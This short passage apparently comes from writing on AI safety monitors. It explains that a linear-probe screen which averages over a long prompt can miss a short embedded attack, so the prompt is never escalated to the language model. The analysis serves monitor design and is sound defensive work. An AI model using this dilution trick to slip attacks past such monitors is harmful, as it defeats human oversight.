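This helps only if the probe is uncertain when it is wrong. If a linear probe averages over a very long prompt that contains a short attack, the prompt may score just like a harmless one, and it would then never be passed to the language model.
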